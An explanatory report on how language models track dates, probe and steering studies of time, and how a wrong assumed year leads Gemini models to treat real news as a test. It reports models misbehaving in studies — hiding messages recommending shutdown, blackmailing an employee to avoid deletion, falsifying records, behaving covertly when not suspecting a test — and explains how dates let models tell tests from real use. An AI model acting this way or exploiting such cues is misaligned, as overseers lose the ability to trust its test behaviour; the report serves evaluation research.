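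Inside ten open models, Li and colleagues found neurons that were more active for "Year" than for "Number". These made up about 0.7% to 1.7% of the neurons examined. In several larger models, the neurons' average activity was lowest near the reference point and rose with distance from it in either direction. Probes suggested that early layers mainly represent a year's size as a number, while later layers represent its distance from the reference point. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that early-layer swaps worked even when a four-digit number wasn't a date. But Li and colleagues did not remove or change any of these neurons, so their results don't show that the neurons cause the ratings. They also did not test whether the compression of distant years leads to anachronism errors.

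### Steering a model towards another period

If activations contain a direction for time, pushing them along it should move a model's writing into another period. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried this on four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. They had each model carry out the same tasks, such as describing a spring morning, once as a person of an earlier period and once as a modern person. The difference between the average activations gave a direction *v*. During writing, they added a small amount of it to the activations *h* at a layer:

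*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + *λ*‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

With *λ* = 0.1, for example, the added push is a tenth as large as the activations. In some versions, the researchers mixed in activations from real historical texts or fitted a smooth curve through the periods to cover the years between them.

Steering markedly changes the style of a model's answers. Asked how one should live a good life, a model steered towards Early Modern English began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". When the same question was asked in Chinese, a model steered towards Old Chinese wrote about filial piety and cited the *Book of Rites*.

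The effect on content was weaker. The researchers asked for lists of, for example, philosophers or inventions, and counted the items that came from after the target period. With the best-performing version for each model, 19% to 30% of the items were too late and 60% to 74% fitted the period. The two shares should add up to 100% by the study's definitions, so some items probably had no usable date. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 35 percentage points.

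An and colleagues removed from *v* the directions that distinguish old wording from modern wording with the same meaning, to separate style from knowledge. This let more later items through for the oldest period, so old style and old content seem to be closely linked in that period. Results for the two later periods stayed stable or improved. With one version of the method, the share of later items, averaged over the periods, fell from 19% to 17% in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B but rose from 28% to 36% in Gemma 2 9B.

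The direction carries language as well as time. When the researchers applied the Old English direction to a request in Chinese, the model replied in Old English. The periods are also very broad, with "modern" English running from 1700 to the present. The method could help someone imitate Shakespeare's contemporaries, but these tests offer no evidence that it could limit a model to what people knew in 1914.

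### Telling outdated answers from other errors

Elbadry and colleagues looked for signs inside a model that its answer may be out of date. They built 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. For each of six models, they recorded whether the answer had changed between the model's training cutoff and April 2026, then sorted the replies. These examples come from Llama 2 7B, which has a cutoff of September 2022:

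| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
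| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Their category "anachronism" is much narrower than anachronism errors in general, covering only old answers to questions whose answers have not changed since the cutoff. A stale-recall answer was already out of date at the cutoff, while an obsolete-current answer was still right then. A confabulation matches nobody in the record, though the record may be incomplete.

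They trained one probe to detect whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. They tested it on new facts and only on questions about years after the cutoff, so that the year in the question would reveal less about the answer. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56. A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99, but some of these groups were small. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave only 18 stale answers in the whole set.

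A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training text ended, so the first probe must be detecting signs that a change was likely. One obvious sign is how often the post changes hands. A formula based only on the rate of past changes reached 0.71, while the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, which is good evidence that the activations contain more information than this rate. But the formula ignored how long the current holder had served, which matters for coaches and elected leaders, so a better formula might close part of the gap.

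The researchers also asked two models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between those dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But some comparisons used more questions than the probes' test sets contained, so they may include facts used to train the probes.

The signal is useful because the model was often confident in outdated answers, and it was more certain of about 31% of them than of a typical correct answer. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its questions, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts. Choosing by the rate of past changes caught 49%, and choosing by the model's uncertainty about its first word caught 45%. But the probe needs access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

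Elbadry and colleagues conclude that a model compares competing names and stores the result, but does not use it to produce the answer. Part of their evidence is a direction that separates stale answers from correct ones. Removing this direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and at most 9% of the answers in three other models. Adding it made the outdated name less likely in all five models they tested, but also made correct answers less likely in several, so it seems to affect the competition between names in general. The direction is also almost unrelated to the one the first probe reads. Their conclusion is plausible, but to test it directly they would have to remove or change the probe's own direction and see whether the answers changed.

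### Why a model can have a date and not use it

These experiments suggest how a model that has learned the right dates can still give an anachronistic answer. To name the president in a given year, it must retrieve information about the office and then use the year to choose among several names. Weakening the second step makes the model name a president from the wrong year.

The same explanation may apply to GPT-4.1, which could not reliably sort presidents even when it had given every date correctly. Writing the dates down probably helps because the model can then use them from the text at every later step, instead of having to retrieve and compare them all at once.

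The link to anachronism errors is still indirect. The removal and steering experiments used small open models, mostly on questions with a single date. None of these studies examined a model's activations while it judged whether a president could have used an invention. Researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong and check whether probes can read both dates from its activations. They could then replace one date in the activations with a much earlier or later one. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not comparing the dates. If the answer changed as it should, the original mistake more likely came from a wrong or imprecise date.

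## When a wrong date makes a model think it is being tested

If a model assumes the year is 2024, a news report from November 2025 describes events that should not have happened yet. The model then looks for another explanation, such as a typo, a faulty clock or a joke. Google's Gemini models have sometimes concluded that they were being tested.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. This includes the date, which determines which events have happened, how old the model's information is and whether the developer could have released the model yet. Evaluation awareness is a narrower term for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model may recognise a real test from its artificial wording even if it has the wrong year, and knowing the right year may not stop it from mistaking an odd but genuine request for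 a test.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early broad test of models' self-knowledge. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one part of it tests whether a model can recognise an evaluation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a newer test, in which a model is given data or log files from pre-training, fine-tuning, testing or deployment (real use) and has to identify which stage it is probably in. Dates can help, because a log from before a model's release can't come from public use.

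*AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, concludes that leading models accurately distinguish tests from ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has done so openly, telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," according to Fortune (2025). In the Gemini cases, by contrast, a model wrongly suspects a test during ordinary use.

### Gemini and the year 2025

The first case comes from a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). A user was working on a script whose output had 2025 timestamps. Gemini 2.5's reasoning described the dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the user's system clock. After the user replied that it was 3 April 2025, the model's reasoning rated a typing error as the most likely explanation, and also considered a wrongly set clock and a test of its awareness of the date.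 Its reply gave the date as 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock", although a model has no such clock.

Other users had the same problem. One explained that Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, gave the models no tools by default, but the Gemini app could look up the date. Another warned that a programmer could waste time looking for a nonexistent clock fault.

According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model refused to accept that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and pictures, it called them AI-generated and listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that the search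 tool was off. Once it was on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

Search did not always correct a model's mistake about the date. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro several questions about current events and read its reasoning. The model had found real news from 2026, but its reasoning treated the reports as possible satire or a simulation, and newly released AI models as speculation. In one case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026. Stating the date is the usual remedy for this mistake, but the reasoning treated it as further evidence that the model was in a test with an invented future. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who saw only the answers would probably not have noticed the problem.

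Google's advice to developers addresses the same weakness. Its templates for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced by Tabbit, tell the model to use the supplied date in its searches and add, "Remember it is 2026 this year." They also give the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, as does Google's Indonesian developer guide, *Panduan Developer Gemini 3*. Stating both dates makes the gap between them explicit, so the model has less reason to treat a later date as a mistake.

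Not every model reacts to a stated date this way. In May 2026, sphelps asked models what they could infer about their own situation (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). GPT-5.5 cited the date in its prompt, 9 May 2026, and reported "very high" confidence that this was the intended current date. This is a single transcript, and "intended" leaves open whether the date was real.

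### What these cases cannot establish

People share conversations because they are strange, so these cases are weak evidence of how often Gemini made this error. The causes are also uncertain. Karpathy suspected that the cause was an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt, which may have given it an old date. In the February case, the model may have treated the news as unlikely whatever the date.

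Nobody in these cases ran the same conversation with an earlier date, so we can't tell whether the date caused the model's suspicion or was only something it mentioned once it was already suspicious. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced the answer.

### From a wrong year to an invented scene

The reasoning in these cases can be reconstructed in five steps, here with a cutoff of January 2025:

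1. My training text ends in January 2025.
2. So it is now about January 2025.
3. This conversation contains reports of events in November 2025.
4. Nobody can report events that have not happened yet.
5. So the reports are a mistake, a joke, fiction or part of a test.

Only the second step is clearly wrong, and the rest would be reasonable if that step were true. A better second step would be to assume that the present is later than January 2025 by an unknown amount, probably a year or more. Reports from November would then be unsurprising.

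A short calculation shows how much depends on this step. Suppose a prompt gives a date ten months after the model's cutoff. Let *t* be the share of all conversations that are tests, and *b* the share of tests that give a date at least that late. Let *q* be the share of genuine conversations that the model expects to take place that late. Assume that genuine prompts always give the true date. By Bayes' rule,

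*P*(test | late date) = *tb* / (*tb* + (1 − *t*)*q*).

With *t* = 5% and *b* = 10%, both invented for this example, the results are:

| Genuine conversations expected this late (*q*) | Probability of a test after reading the date |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% |

The evidence is the same in every row. If a model expects people to use it for a year, starting between one and 13 months after its cutoff, *q* is about 70%, and a late date lowers the probability of a test. If a model assumes the present date is its cutoff, *q* is close to zero, so the same date looks like strong evidence of a test.

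The assumption about tests matters much less. If half of all tests used late dates, the result in the first row would rise only to about 4%.

More evidence can correct a low *q*, but not a *q* of zero. The model in the fourth row puts the probability of a test at 84%. If it reads three independent articles, each three times as likely to exist if the late date is real, that probability falls to about 16%. But if a model treats every article as equally easy to fake, reading them doesn't change its estimate. Karpathy's account of Gemini 3 resembles this case. Pages that a model finds through its own search should count for more than pages a user supplies, because they are harder for the user to fake.

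The calculation shows what a model should conclude from its assumptions. It does not show that Gemini computes probabilities in this way.

### Controlled measurements

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It studies unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. The researchers ran 23 models through 11 invented scenarios, 628,653 times in all, and varied 12 features independently, including the scenario's date, which took eight values from July 2024 to April 2026.

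The date had no notably consistent effect on unsanctioned behaviour. Where the researchers had access to the models' reasoning, they also searched it for signs of evaluation awareness. Claude Opus 4.5 stated or considered the possibility of a test in 30% of the runs they checked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 46%. Haiku's rate ranged from 11% to 96% across scenarios. Threats to the model, or a conflict between its goals and people's, at most roughly doubled the odds of such a remark. The researchers did not single out the date when discussing what influenced these rates.

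This is some evidence against a large, general effect of the date, but it doesn't settle the Gemini question. The study's dates covered less than two years, and January 2025 came after Llama 3.3 70B's cutoff but before Haiku 4.5's. Grouping dates by their distance from each model's cutoff would test the idea more directly.

Changing the date can also alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested, as the benchmark results described earlier show. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 to see whether such changes had a consistent direction.

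Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no pattern over the year, though we might expect one if later dates made models more suspicious and this affected their answers. On the multiple-choice tests, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as chance. For the one model they checked, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy by about as much as changing the date did.

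The date can change the results of safety tests too. Zahran and colleagues reproduced a set of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, on Llama 3.2 3B. Switching to another plausible date made 15% to 32% of them fail. A tester who saw jailbreaks fail after moving a scenario past the cutoff might wrongly conclude that the model had recognised a test.

A better experiment would run the same conversations with several dates before the model's cutoff and several after it, and count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning. It would also need a control with another harmless change to the prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in such mentions from 10% to 15% of conversations, a tester would need about 680 separate conversations on each side of the cutoff.

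### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on test awareness, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Counts can also change for reasons other than awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more of these remarks from that model than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to a rise in refusals and to how the model worded them than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

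Asking the model directly whether it is being tested is not reliable either. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* used 162 different questions because the answer depended so much on the wording.

A third method is to train a probe on the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with probes for birth years, the model may not use the information the probe detects, and the probe may be detecting the formal style of test questions. To study the effect of dates, researchers could train a probe on prompts without dates and then check whether its output changes when they add a late date.

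### When a model takes real use for a test

If a model often suspects a test during real use, a developer who reads "this is a test" in its reasoning learns little about whether the conversation really is one. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a test, and that the model suspects a test in 80% of the tests and 10% of the genuine conversations. Only about 7% of its suspicions would be correct.

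The model's test results also become harder to interpret. The model may behave well out of caution that disappears once it accepts a situation as real, or behave badly because it believes nothing in the scenario has consequences.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. Researchers can look for metagaming without first establishing whether the model believes it is being tested. The term would suit the Gemini cases, where the model's reasoning moved between satire, a simulation, a faulty clock and a test as explanations.

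False suspicion may also do direct harm. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* argues that it plausibly causes made-up answers, confusion and misaligned behaviour in ordinary use. In one scenario that Järviniemi and colleagues used, a model that filters email receives an internal security alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company's control. The researchers accept that a model might mistake the alert for a system test and classify it as spam, which in a real company could hide a real incident.

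### When the date gives a test away

A model that estimates the present date accurately creates a different problem for testers. Many tests use invented companies, saved web pages and fixed dates, and this material becomes outdated. A model with the correct date could infer that a scenario is artificial because its "latest" news is a year old.

Andon Labs, which runs simulated tests of AI models, ran into a version of this problem in September 2025 and described it in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*. OpenAI's software gave GPT-5 models the real date, so a scenario set on another day contained two conflicting dates. In one run, GPT-5 mini noticed that the user's date was 10 August 2026 but its system date was 17 September 2025, and considered asking whether to simulate the 2026 date. In this case the model was in a simulation, and the date helped it recognise that.

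Removing the second date would not solve the problem for long, according to a comment on *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*. A released model with internet access can find the real date and conclude that its testing is probably over. A model still in testing could infer from a missing or oddly limited internet connection that it has probably not been released. The comment adds that this would be a problem even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

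Training can also make a model behave differently after a given date, so good behaviour on one date does not guarantee good behaviour on another.

Testers can at least avoid careless clues, such as file timestamps that conflict with the date in the prompt. If the provider adds the real date, it is simplest to set the scenario on the day of the test and update its details. This is harder for a simulation that covers several months, because the simulated date has to move away from the real one.

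### Would constant suspicion keep models well behaved?

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test, which might make constant suspicion seem useful. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes editing a model's reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test increased covert behaviour, and inserting such remarks from another transcript reduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites a similar result from Anthropic. When researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress such remarks, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

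The main reply is that the effect depends on the kind of artificial situation the model thinks it is in. Google DeepMind examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of scenarios. In one, Gemini had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data was missing. In another, it could blackmail an employee who was about to delete it. A second model read the full reasoning and judged whether Gemini treated the scenario as artificial.

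Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly did so as it did overall. The average hid opposite effects:

| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to make it break its rules | Fewer |
| A safety test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Google DeepMind reports a correlation and does not claim that these beliefs caused the behaviour. In some runs, Gemini called the scenario an ethics test and still falsified the data. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that suspicion always makes a model more careful. The study did not examine dates, but in the February 2026 case Gemini often treated the news as fiction or a simulation in its reasoning, which is closest to the last row of the table.

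Constant suspicion would also be hard to maintain. In Karpathy's conversation, Gemini 3 accepted what year it was once it could search the web. If a model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, it might behave worse once it had convincing evidence that the situation was real, when its actions could do the most damage.

Another objection applies to any reliance on a false belief. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that consistent, serious misbehaviour caused by a tendency to form unreasonable beliefs should count as a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. On this view, a developer could not excuse a model that ignored a real emergency by saying it had thought the emergency was a drill.

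The same post quotes a suggested guideline from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Claude should generally do tasks in the way people evidently intended, partly because training environments "can be difficult to tell apart from real usage". A model that followed this guideline would not need to decide whether a situation was real before acting responsibly, so a mistake about the date would do less harm. Testers could check this by running the same scenario with dates before and after the model's cutoff. The model's reasoning might mention a test more often with the later dates, but its actions should stay the same.
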